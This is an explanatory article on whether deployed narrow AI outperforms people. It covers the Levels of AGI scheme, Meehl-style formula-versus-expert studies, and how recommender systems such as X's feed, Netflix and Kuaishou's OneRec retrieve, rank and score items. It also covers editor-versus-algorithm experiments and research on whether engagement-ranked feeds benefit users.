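# Deployed AI systems that outperform people at narrow tasks: recommendation, surveillance and self-driving cars

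## What it means for a deployed AI system to outperform people

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that performs one task or a small set of related tasks, rather than most of the work a person can do. Much of the AI in daily use is narrow. Recommendation systems select and rank posts, songs and products for each user. Police forces use software that compares faces, reads number plates or detects gunshots. Driverless taxis carry passengers on public roads. Developers, operators and commentators often claim that such systems already outperform people. This claim has decades of evidence behind it in some areas and very little in others, and its meaning depends on the task, the setting and which people the system is compared with.

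### The claim and an objection to it

In *The AI Revolution*, an early popular account, the blogger Tim Urban (2015) wrote that the world already ran on narrow AI, which he defined as machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence or efficiency at a specific thing". His examples included anti-lock brakes, spam filters, Pandora's music recommendations, Amazon's product suggestions, Facebook's Newsfeed and the self-driving car that Google was then testing.

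Under this definition, any program that counts as narrow AI already matches people, so the examples illustrate the definition but don't test it. Programs that play chess, checkers and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* could be compared with human champions, but Urban named no human competitor for the Newsfeed, and it is hard to think of one. Because it includes the words "or efficiency", the definition also covers systems that are only faster or cheaper than a person.

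Katz (2017), in *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, argued that claims of machines surpassing people depend on a narrow view of intelligence as learning from data which output to give for which input. For example, developers at DeepMind said that their program, which learned Atari video games from only the screen images and the score, had reached human level. Katz, drawing on work by Lake and colleagues, replied that the program had needed about 38 days' worth of play, and that a person with two hours' practice could beat it at games that call for longer planning. The program would also need retraining to lose on purpose or to just barely reach the next level. Katz also ran Google's captioning software on news photographs. For a 1960 picture of US marshals escorting Ruby Bridges, a six-year-old Black girl, to a desegregated school, it produced the caption "a group of men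 standing next to each other".

Much of this is compatible with Urban's claim, which was only about specific things. A program can miss the point of a photograph and still sort a million photographs into categories with fewer mistakes than a person would make. The captioning software also dates from 2015, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current systems. But Katz also pointed out that narrow systems cannot work without a metric. The builder of such a system must first choose a number to represent doing the job well, and any later claim that the system outperforms people is a claim about that number.

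### The "superhuman narrow" standard

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) uses a much stricter sense of "better than people". It proposes a common vocabulary for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It grades systems on generality and performance. Generality is either narrow, meaning a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general. Performance runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5, and the thresholds for levels 2 to 4 are percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. A program that writes English is therefore compared with people who are literate and fluent in English, not with everybody.

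| Level | Threshold | Examples of narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2 Competent | At least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, toxicity detectors |
| 3 Expert | At least 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4 Virtuoso | At least 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
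| 5 Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

A superhuman narrow AI system does one thing better than every human being. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold in this category because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. They place Deep Blue one level lower, although it beat the world chess champion. Two of the three systems they list as superhuman, AlphaFold and AlphaZero, are DeepMind's own. They call their placements approximate and propose no benchmark that would settle them.

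The performance table does not include recommendation feeds, face-matching tools or driverless cars. Morris and colleagues expect that a future car able to drive itself everywhere would reach level 4 or 5. They mention recommender systems only to illustrate a way of using AI, and do not rate them. To rate a deployed system properly, an evaluator would need to test it and a sample of skilled people on the same inputs, then compare its result with those of the best people. Chess tournaments already provide this kind of comparison. It is harder to make for driving, because a city's drivers have a crash record but no recognized best driver, and for recommendation, because no profession picks videos for millions of strangers one at a time. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, finds that existing efforts to measure general AI also lack robust comparisons with human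 performance.

The distinction between narrow and general systems is also crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a criticism of it by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who think generality comes in degrees and propose five. This matters for driving, which combines seeing, predicting what others will do, planning a route and handling unexpected events. A car can be excellent at some of these and poor at others.

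A system may also perform worse in use than in tests. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert for the quality of its pictures, but acknowledged that it might be only Competent in practice because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best pictures.

### Formulas against experts

The oldest systematic evidence that machines can match people concerns formulas simple enough to work out on paper. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a fixed rule makes better forecasts about a person when both have the same facts. Such forecasts include whether a prisoner will break parole or a student will get good grades.

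The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. For each parolee, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age, type of offence and previous offences, were favourable. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that prison psychiatrists, who made their own forecasts, were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left a sizable share of cases undecided, while the count gave an answer for every one. Figures in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) put the count slightly ahead on successes too, at 86 percent correct against 85 and 80 percent for two psychiatrists.

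A 1943 study by Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation at predicting freshmen's grades. The counsellors interviewed each student and read an eight-page personal record, personality and interest scores, and the results of several extra aptitude tests. The equation used only a college aptitude score and the high school record. The two methods were about equally accurate for women, and the equation was more accurate for men. By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, and Grove and Meehl count the formula as equal or superior in all of them.

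The fullest test came much later, when Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10 percent more accurate than people on average. Grove and Meehl, describing the same project before its full publication, counted 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. Formulas won in 64 studies, people won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly level. A win required a lead about as large as 60 percent correct predictions against 50 percent. Depending on the analysis, Grove and colleagues found clear wins for formulas in 33 to 47 percent of studies and for people in 6 to 16 percent.

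So it is accurate to say that formulas "match or beat" people, since they tied about as often as they won. The result is still strong because the reviewers included only studies in which the human had at least the same information as the formula. Neither long experience nor professional training made much difference. The reviewers had hoped to find areas where human judgement does better, but the eight studies that favoured people had nothing obvious in common.

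Recht, who writes on machine learning and decision theory, argues that the contest all but decides itself once both sides accept Meehl's rules. The question must have a short list of possible outcomes. The data must be in a form a machine can read. And the judge scores each method by its average over many cases:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} S(p_i, y_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the prediction for person $i$, $y_i$ is what happened, and $S$ is the score for that pair. Suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 80 of them will stay out of trouble. A rule that predicts success for everyone scores 80. An expert who predicts failure for ten of them beats the rule only if more than half of those ten fail, when the failure rate for the whole group is one in five. An expert who knows only the shared record will on average score lower than the rule by making such predictions.

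An expert may know something that is not in the record. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the table. Meehl accepted this, but answered that one can still count how often such hunches are right. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the general pattern, in which the rules of evaluation implicitly determine which procedure is best.

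This evidence applies much better to some deployed AI systems than to others. Predicting whether a user will click on a video is close to an ideal Meehl problem, with two outcomes, plentiful records and an operator who cares about the average. Judging whether two photographs show the same person also has a yes-or-no answer, but the data are images rather than a table of facts. Driving fits badly because it is a continuous stream of choices, and one broken-leg case, such as a child behind a parked van, can matter more than a thousand uneventful miles.

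### Accuracy, speed, scale and consistency

A machine can outperform a person in accuracy, speed, scale or consistency, and people who say that a system "outperforms humans" often mean only one of these. Accuracy is the share of cases the system gets right. Speed is how quickly it responds, which matters far more in emergency braking than in a parole hearing. Scale is how many cases it can handle. Consistency means that the same input gets the same answer every time. Consistency also has a drawback, because a flaw in the software recurs wherever the software runs, while a thousand clerks make at least partly different mistakes.

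A program can be less accurate than a person and still get more work right because it handles far more cases. In a made-up example, an office receives a million documents a day. A clerk sorts 500 of them with 98 percent accuracy, getting 490 right and 10 wrong. A program sorts the full million with 90 percent accuracy, getting 900,000 right and 100,000 wrong. The program's error rate is five times the clerk's, but it sorts more than 1,800 times as many documents correctly.

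Whether the program is an improvement on the clerk depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose each correctly sorted document adds one point and each mistake subtracts two. The program then scores 700,000 and the clerk 470. If a mistake subtracts ten points, because it sends a bill or a police officer to the wrong address, the program scores minus 100,000 and the clerk 390. The answer also depends on what the office would do without the program. With 2,000 clerks, it could sort every document at the higher accuracy and make 20,000 mistakes instead of 100,000. If it would never hire them, most documents would stay unsorted without the program.

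### Which people, and under what conditions

The human benchmark is the group of people, and their measured record, with which an evaluator compares a system. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent review of machine and human skill, a program called Loki played limit Texas hold 'em better than the average person in 1997, but not at world-class level. A program that no human could beat arrived in 2015. Between 1997 and 2015, whether computers outplayed people at this game depended on which people they were compared with.

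An unaided expert is not always the right comparison either, because experts seldom work without tools. Morris and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where a comparison with an unassisted driver would not be the most informative one because the realistic alternative is a person using some driver-assistance technology. Any reading of crash statistics for driverless taxis depends on this choice of comparison. Often the real alternative is an institution, which offers second opinions and appeals and tends to ask for more information before deciding. A program that outperforms one official may still do worse than that official's office as a whole.

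Operating conditions are the places, inputs and circumstances in which a system is used and for which its results hold. In February 2015 a Microsoft program reached an error rate of 4.94 percent on ImageNet, a standard test in which software assigns photographs to 1,000 categories, compared with a reported 5.1 percent for people. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that people and the program failed on different pictures. People mixed up breeds of dog or forgot that a category existed, while the program failed on pictures that required context or abstract understanding. A test set with fewer dogs and more pictures of odd situations could have reversed the result.

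Grove and Meehl excluded studies in which the expert and the formula had judged different individuals, because one side might have had easier cases. Outside the laboratory, people and machines routinely handle different cases. A company chooses the streets its cars drive on, and a police force chooses where to put its cameras, so the machine's record and the human record may cover different work.

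### Task performance and benefit

Everything so far concerns task performance, meaning how well a system does on the measure set for its task. A system can perform well without providing a benefit, which means leaving the people it affects, users and others, better off. This is most likely when the measure is a proxy objective, a measurable target that a system optimises in place of the outcome that is wanted. Katz gives the example of citation counts, which are easy to collect but a poor measure of good science. The same essay quotes Microsoft researchers on predicting clicks, where an extra 0.1 percent of accuracy could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars in earnings. That figure measures the company's gain and not whether users were glad they clicked. Most social media feeds face this problem because they optimise engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time and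 replies.

A claim that a deployed system outperforms people therefore raises four questions, all of which apply even to Burgess's simple parole count.

1. What is the task, and what measure stands for doing it well? For Burgess the task was to forecast conduct on parole, and the measure was the share of correct forecasts.
2. Which humans are on the other side? They were prison psychiatrists, who could decline to answer, and not the parole board that made the decisions.
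3. Under what conditions does the result hold? The cases came from three Illinois prisons in the 1920s.
4. Who gains and who loses? Burgess, on Recht's account, hoped for a more liberal and less political parole system. Present-day critics of such scores object that they are opaque, and that predicting who will reoffend does nothing to find out what would help. The percentages of correct forecasts cannot settle that dispute.

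## How recommendation systems choose, and whether they choose better than people

Burgess's parole count made one forecast for each prisoner. Whenever somebody opens an app, a recommendation system makes a similar forecast for each of many items, estimating how likely the person is to click on, watch or reply to it. It then shows the items with the highest estimates first. Because nobody does this job by hand, the few direct comparisons with people cover small parts of it, such as guessing which jokes a friend will enjoy or choosing one article for the front page of a news site.

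### From a request to a feed

The For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because its code is public. X released the code on January 20, 2026. X's owner, Elon Musk, had announced the release ten days earlier and promised to repeat it every four weeks, as the marketing publication PPC Land (2026) reported.

When a user opens the feed, the first stage, retrieval, narrows the available posts to a list of candidates. According to the documentation X published with the code, a component called Thunder supplies posts from accounts the user follows, and another called Phoenix Retrieval finds posts from other accounts.

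Retrieval exists mainly to save time. If a ranking model needed a thousandth of a second to assess one post, it would need almost 28 hours to assess 100 million posts, but only one second to assess 1,000. Retrieval therefore uses a quick, rough method to narrow down the posts, and the slower ranking model assesses only those that remain.

That slower model ranks the candidates. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and adapted the code from Grok-1, a language model that the company xAI had released. For each candidate post, the model predicts the probability that the user will engage with it in various ways, and the system combines these probabilities into a score.

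The last stage, re-ranking, adjusts the list as a whole. Ten posts about the same football match might all score well but be dull to see together, so a system may spread them out, drop posts the user has already seen and insert advertisements. On Netflix, this stage has to build an entire page. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes one algorithm that selects and orders the rows of the homepage and others that order the titles within each row.

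The division into retrieval and ranking is at least ten years old. In 2016, Covington, Adams and Sargin described YouTube's recommender as two neural networks, one that narrowed millions of videos to hundreds and one that ranked those. X's recommender still uses these two steps. In an update dated May 15, X (2026) added trained model files and a single program that runs retrieval and then ranking, in the same order as the live service.

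### How software compares a person with a film

Retrieval and ranking both need a way to compare a user with an item. Most large systems represent each item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each user as a list of the same length. To compare the two, the software multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results. For example, with made-up embeddings of two numbers each, a user with (2, −1) scores 2 with a film at (1, 0) and −0.5 with a film at (0.5, 1.5), so the first film is the better match.

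Real embeddings are much longer, and no one decides in advance what each number means. Training adjusts the numbers until the items people chose tend to get high match scores. For *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues trained embeddings on 35 days of viewing by about 2 million Netflix subscribers in the United States, who had roughly 7,000 titles to choose from. They gave their main model no genres or cast lists, but it still placed the children's film *Despicable Me 4* close to *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* (a similarity of 0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1) and far from the adult drama *A Man in Full* (−0.53). It also placed the dating show *Love Is Blind* near *Married at First Sight*.

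This model builds its description of a viewer by weighting the embeddings of everything the person has watched and combining them into one list of numbers. Watching a new title changes the description immediately, and the model doesn't have to store a separate taste profile for each of its millions of viewers. But it has almost nothing to work with when a person has no viewing history, and this weakness matters a great deal when the model is compared with a human editor.

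### From predictions to a score

A feed has to turn several predictions about a post into one number. The usual way is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_{a} w_a \, P(a \mid u, i)$$

Here $P(a \mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ takes action $a$ on item $i$, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives that action. The model in X's May 2026 release predicts 19 kinds of action. Likes, replies, reposts and shares raise a post's score, while blocking the author, reporting the post or marking it "not interested" lowers it.

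The following example uses invented numbers for three posts and three actions. A like has a weight of 1, a reply 10, and a "not interested" click −20.

| Post | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score | Score if a reply has weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| A political provocation | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| An explanation of a news story | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

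The provocation scores 0.05 + 10 × 0.06 − 20 × 0.010 = 0.45, which puts it at the top of the feed. The news explanation comes second and the holiday photo last. If the company lowers the weight of a reply from 10 to 2, the order reverses, even though the predictions stay the same.

A person could in principle compete with the software on the predictions, since each of them turns out right or wrong often enough to check. The weights, however, express what the company wants from the feed. Twitter's earlier formula, which the company had also published, gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, noted that platforms change such weights frequently. A company can tune its weights against some later outcome, but somebody still has to pick that outcome. Netflix, for example, uses plays and thumbs-up ratings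 as stand-ins for whether members keep subscribing.

### One model in place of several

In a chain of stages, a post that retrieval misses can never reach the ranker, however much the user would have liked it. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has replaced its chain of retrieval, coarse ranking and fine ranking with a single system, OneRec, for part of its traffic. OneRec is a generative recommender, which produces recommendations in roughly the way a language model produces text. Such systems usually represent each item as a short sequence of codes and learn to predict the codes of the next item from a user's history. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), OneRec generates a whole list at once, so the choice of each item can depend on the others.

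*OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) reports that OneRec handled 25 percent of requests on Kuaishou's two apps. Time spent rose by 0.54 percent in the main app and 1.24 percent in the lighter version, while running costs fell to 10.6 percent of the older pipeline's. The survey reports a 1.68 percent gain in total watch time. It attributes much of the cost saving to using a single model, which doesn't have to pass data between stages, and reports that use of the available computing capacity rose from 11 to 28.8 percent. These are the company's own results, and they compare one automated system with another.

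Kuaishou has since extended the approach. The *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026) lists a second version of OneRec, a version that reasons in text before it recommends, and related models for live streaming and online shopping. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also works on generative recommenders. In a 2024 paper cited in *Variable-Length Semantic IDs for Recommender Systems* (2026), Zhai and colleagues at Meta presented models with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Many of a recommender's parameters are often in its tables of item embeddings, so the parameter count isn't a good guide to how such a model compares with a chatbot.

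Netflix members watched about 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, or more than 500 million hours a day. Aridor and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of that viewing to recommendations, but the percentage comes from a 2015 Netflix paper. It also counts every play that began with a recommendation, even if the viewer would have searched for the title anyway.

### What personalisation adds over simpler methods

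Measuring the effect of Netflix's recommendations requires estimating what people would have watched if it had recommended other titles. This is difficult because Netflix recommends titles to the people most likely to want them. Someone who watches a recommended thriller may have chosen it because of the recommendation, or may like thrillers and have watched it anyway.

Zielnicki and colleagues separated the two with a model of choice. Leaving out some detail, the appeal of title $j$ to viewer $i$ is

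$$v_{ij} = A_i \cdot B_j + \beta_j R_{ij}$$

where $A_i$ describes the viewer, $B_j$ is the title's embedding, and $\beta_j$ is a bonus that applies only if the homepage recommends the title ($R_{ij} = 1$). The probability that the viewer picks the title on a given day is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{v_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_k e^{v_{ik}}}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of watching nothing. Netflix adds some randomness to its recommendations to learn from the results, and the researchers used this randomness to estimate the bonus. They then calculated how many viewers would still play something if simpler methods chose the recommendations.

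| Recommendations replaced by | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everybody | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, the type of method Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% | +37.5% |

Matrix factorisation also represents users and titles as embeddings, but it makes less use of viewing order. Concentration here means a standard index that rises when a few titles account for a larger share of all viewing.

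On these figures, personalisation has a clear but moderate effect. A homepage that showed everybody the same hits would keep 88 percent of the engagement, and a random one would keep 84 percent. Many subscribers evidently arrive intending to watch something, and they can search if the homepage doesn't help. A few percent is still worth a lot of money to a company of this size. Netflix estimates internally that going back to matrix factorisation would cost about as much as replacing matrix factorisation with a plain popularity list would have cost in 2015. At the time, the company valued that difference at more than $1 billion.

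The researchers also asked why viewers who are recommended a title are so much more likely to watch it than average viewers who aren't. About 51 percent of the difference arises because these viewers were more likely to watch the title anyway (selection). Another 42 percent arises because they respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would (targeting). Only 7 percent is the effect that a place on the homepage would have on any viewer. Targeting helped moderately popular titles most. Viewers find big hits without it, and the most obscure titles may be too niche to target well.

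These results come from a simulation, which the researchers checked against a real experiment. For five weeks, Netflix showed more of certain kinds of title to eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did watch. But the simulation used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, which may exaggerate the 4 percent gap. The researchers see a bias in the other direction, since users would probably trust the homepage less once its suggestions got worse. All of the researchers worked for Netflix, one as a paid contractor and the rest as employees, and they decline to draw conclusions about how much users gain.

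A real experiment on a smaller change supports the same conclusion. From February to April 2025, Netflix ran a test on 8.56 million subscribers, keeping some on a frozen version of the recommender while the others received every improvement its engineers released over 60 days. The gains were too small for an individual subscriber to notice. Aridor and colleagues found that the improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37 percent, the number of different titles people played by 1.2 percent, and thumbs-up ratings by 0.57 percent, but the average title people played was no better a match than before.

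### Guessing what a friend will find funny

None of these studies compares recommendation systems with people. *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) does, on the task of predicting which jokes a particular person will find funny. This task should favour people, because humour depends on context and shared experience, and friends and couples have had years to learn what makes each other laugh.

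The researchers recruited 75 pairs of people, among them spouses and close friends, and used 33 jokes, according to *It's No Joke*, a short account of the study on a website about recommender systems. The program relied on data about how other people had reacted to the jokes, as a column in the Valley News (2016) explained when the work first circulated, and had no understanding of the jokes themselves. If people who liked the same few jokes as you also liked the one about the boomerang, the program predicts that you will too.

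The recommender predicted people's taste in jokes more accurately than strangers, friends and family members did. The comparison is fairer than most because both sides made the same kind of prediction for one person at a time, so the software gained no advantage from speed or volume. A friend presumably knows far more about the recipient than a handful of joke ratings can convey, but may not know which parts of that knowledge help predict the recipient's reaction to a particular joke.

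The experiment also favored the software, because the list of jokes was short and fixed and the program had ratings for all of them. A friend can recommend a joke that nobody has rated, or one about something that happened at lunch, but the experiment didn't measure that. People may also be better than software at recommending to users with unusual tastes, since Krishnan, Konstan and colleagues reported in 2008 that even strangers could do better than an automated recommender for such users.

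Yeomans and colleagues found that people were nevertheless reluctant to rely on the recommender. A better prediction is of little use to someone who ignores it, but on most platforms users have no real choice, because the software orders the feed before they see it.

### An editor against a program on a news site

The largest direct comparison between a human editor and a recommendation program ran from December 2017 to May 2018 on the homepage of a major German news site with over 20 million visitors a month (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021, *The Editor and the Algorithm*). Each time a reader arrived, the site randomly showed one of two homepages. On one, a human editor had ordered all the articles, the same for everyone. On the other, the editor still chose the first three articles, but a program chose the fourth for that particular reader.

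The program followed a method that Google engineers developed for Google News and published in 2010. It used the reader's past clicks and the current interests of all other readers to estimate how likely the reader was to click on articles in each of several hundred categories. It then promoted an article from the category with the highest estimate. It could choose only among the roughly 80 articles that the editor had already put on the homepage.

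Whether the program or the editor did better depends on how the results are averaged. Over all visits, the program's choice drew 1.1 percent fewer clicks than the editor's. When the researchers compared each reader's visits only with other visits by the same reader, the program's choice drew 3.75 percent more. Visits by people who came only once, about a fifth of the sample, don't affect the second result, so it comes closer to measuring the effect on returning readers.

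The amount of personal data explains much of the difference. The editor did better for readers with up to three earlier visits, who accounted for about a third of all sessions. The program overtook the editor at around five visits. At 50 visits its choice drew 18.5 percent more clicks than the editor's, and its lead grew little after that. The site recognised readers by a browser cookie, so it would have treated a regular reader with a new phone as a new reader.

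The editor also did better with surprising news. The program's slot drew fewer clicks on politics articles during the unexpected turns in the talks to form a German government in early 2018, and fewer on sports articles when German athletes won gold at the Winter Olympics. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where Sen worked at the time, attributed this to the lack of data on a story that has just broken. The program did as well as the editor for readers whose habits were close to the average, even without personal data, but it needed a longer history to catch up for readers with less common interests.

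The third situation arose by accident. A programmer had fixed the year in the code as 2017, so for the first six days of January 2018 the program kept using December's personal data. Clicks on its slot fell 11 percent below the editor's. The loss was smaller for readers with a long history, so old data evidently helped somewhat, but the program needed a steady supply of new data to outperform the editor.

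The program's gains probably came from a better match between article and reader, rather than from readers liking to feel that a page is made for them. The researchers tested the second explanation by showing 1,413 people a mock homepage on which the fourth article, chosen at random, sometimes carried the label "Recommended for you". The label made no difference to clicks.

The contest was judged by clicks, which favored the program, because editors may also want readers to see important stories. Claussen and colleagues think the two goals were close in practice, since the site depended on advertising and its editors watched the traffic figures. They concede that if the editors didn't care about clicks at all, the results would overstate the value of the program's data.

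In the final version of the study, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) still concluded that the program can outperform the editor on average, and that the editor does relatively better where there is little personal data or tastes vary more. They calculated from their results that the best combination of the two would raise clicks by up to 13 percent, but they did not test a homepage that combined them. The obvious way to combine them is to have the editor choose for new visitors and the program choose for regular readers.

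Both contests used old software. A modern ranking model, which processes a long sequence of a user's actions, would probably increase the program's lead among regular readers. Language models might also narrow the editor's lead on breaking news, since they can process the text of a story before anyone has clicked on it. Neither kind of model would have a history for a first-time visitor.

### How much of the advantage is accuracy

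The evidence suggests that software with a record of someone's past choices can predict their next choice better than an experienced editor who writes for everybody, and in the case of jokes, better than a friend or spouse. The editor does better when there is no such record, or when the day's news has changed what everyone wants to read. The changed news is like the broken leg in Meehl's example, where a formula predicts that a professor will go to the movies but a person who knows he has broken his leg can correct the prediction.

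Even among regular readers, accuracy explains only part of the program's 18.5 percent lead. The editor had to choose one article for the whole audience, while the program could choose a different one for each reader. Nobody showed the editor an individual's reading history and asked for a choice for that person. That test would separate skill at judging readers from the ability to give each one a different article, and the editor might well do better in it than on a shared homepage.

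But no news site could afford to work that way. The German site had about 500,000 visitors on a typical day. If an editor took ten seconds to pick a fourth article for each of them, the job would fill about 174 eight-hour shifts every day, for a slot that attracts about 3 percent of the site's clicks. Claussen and colleagues estimated that automating the whole homepage would bring in about $18,000 a month in extra advertising revenue, assuming the 3.75 percent gain applied to every slot. That would cover the $7,200 a month they allowed for a data scientist but very few additional editors.

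Scale is therefore the larger part of the advantage, and personalisation depends on it. People can choose a film for a friend or a front page for a national newspaper. But nobody can search all of a social network's posts and rank the results for one user in the time an app takes to open, let alone for millions of users at once, so there is no human benchmark for the whole task.

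## Whether engagement-ranked feeds leave users better off

The German news site's program and Netflix's recommender were successful as measured by clicks and viewing. A feed leaves its users better off only if they are also glad to have seen what they clicked on. Engagement is an imperfect proxy for that, because a feed can correctly predict every click and still show users things they aren't glad to have seen.

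### Why a correct prediction can fail the user

When companies treat longer sessions as a sign of happier users, they assume that people's choices show what they want, an assumption known as revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions this assumption with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. The paper models a platform that aims only to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour, not from the pursuit of profit.

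In the model, each user has a thoughtful side, system 2, and an impulsive side, system 1. Only what system 2 values counts as a benefit. The user looks at posts or videos one after another, and after each item there is a probability $q$ that system 2 still wants more. While it does, an item is worth $\bar v$ on average. For each item, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could be doing. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. The user may still continue, because each item has a probability $p$ of appealing to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content.

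The average number of items in a session, $E[T]$, and the average net value to the user, $E[S]$, are then

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants. The second covers the items after that, which lengthen the session and each leave the user worse off by $W$. If $E[S]$ would be negative, the user stays away and both values are zero.

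In the following example, with invented numbers, $W$ is 1 and $\bar v$ is 1.5.

| Content | Items the user wants, 1/(1−q) | Moreishness, p | Average session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 10 | 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 10 | 0.5 | 11 items | 4 |
| Very moreish | 10 | 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 10 | 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| More worthwhile, not moreish | 14 | 0 | 14 items | 7 |

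An engineer who saw average sessions grow from 10 items to 14 could not tell from that number whether users had gained or lost, because they lose four-fifths of the original value with the very moreish feed and gain 40 percent with the more worthwhile one. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, sessions are longest exactly where the user gains nothing. In this example, that point is a $p$ of 5/6, with sessions of 15 items. If the platform makes the feed any more moreish, the user abruptly goes from these longest sessions to leaving the platform.

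A moreish video may also be a good one. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness $p$, so that $\bar v = 1.5 + 0.5p$. The net value of a session then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.55. After that it falls, reaching zero at a $p$ of about 0.9, where sessions average between 19 and 20 items. Sessions keep getting longer as $p$ rises, so their length doesn't show when net value starts to fall.

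The model shows that people can use a platform more while getting less value from it, but it can't show how often this happens. It also assumes, in platforms' favor, that users foresee how a session will go and can decide not to open the app, so on average nobody in the model ends up worse off than if the platform did not exist. Real people may open an app out of habit, or because all their friends are on it.

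### What users say about the posts chosen for them

To find out whether engagement and value diverge in practice, researchers need a measure of what users want that doesn't come from their clicks. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read the two sets mixed together in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

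Overall, participants rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers vary) higher than the recent ones. On a typical bell-shaped measure, a rise of 0.06 SD would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, while a rise of 0.5 SD would move them to the 69th. Participants rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the recent ones.

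Participants also judged that the writers of the ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD), and that the political tweets among them were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both 0.24 SD). After reading the ranked tweets, participants felt angrier themselves (0.27 SD) and thought worse of their political opponents (0.17 SD). But they also felt slightly happier (0.12 SD), so the ranking seems to have selected for strong emotion in general, especially anger.

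Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues therefore conclude that the ranking matched what users did better than what they said they wanted, particularly in politics. Their study covered only one point in time, and participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Answering questions about 20 tweets in a row also differs from scrolling past them. Stated preferences are an imperfect guide too, since someone may say they want less political anger because it sounds like the right answer.

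### Turning the ranking off, and turning it on

A tweet that annoys someone for a minute may have no effect a month later, so researchers looking for lasting effects have to change people's feeds and wait. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports the largest such test, conducted with Meta on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users around the 2020 US election. For three months, a random part of each group had a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while the rest kept the ranked feed.

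People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) notes that related experiments on Meta's platforms also found no effect on political attitudes from reducing reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertisements.

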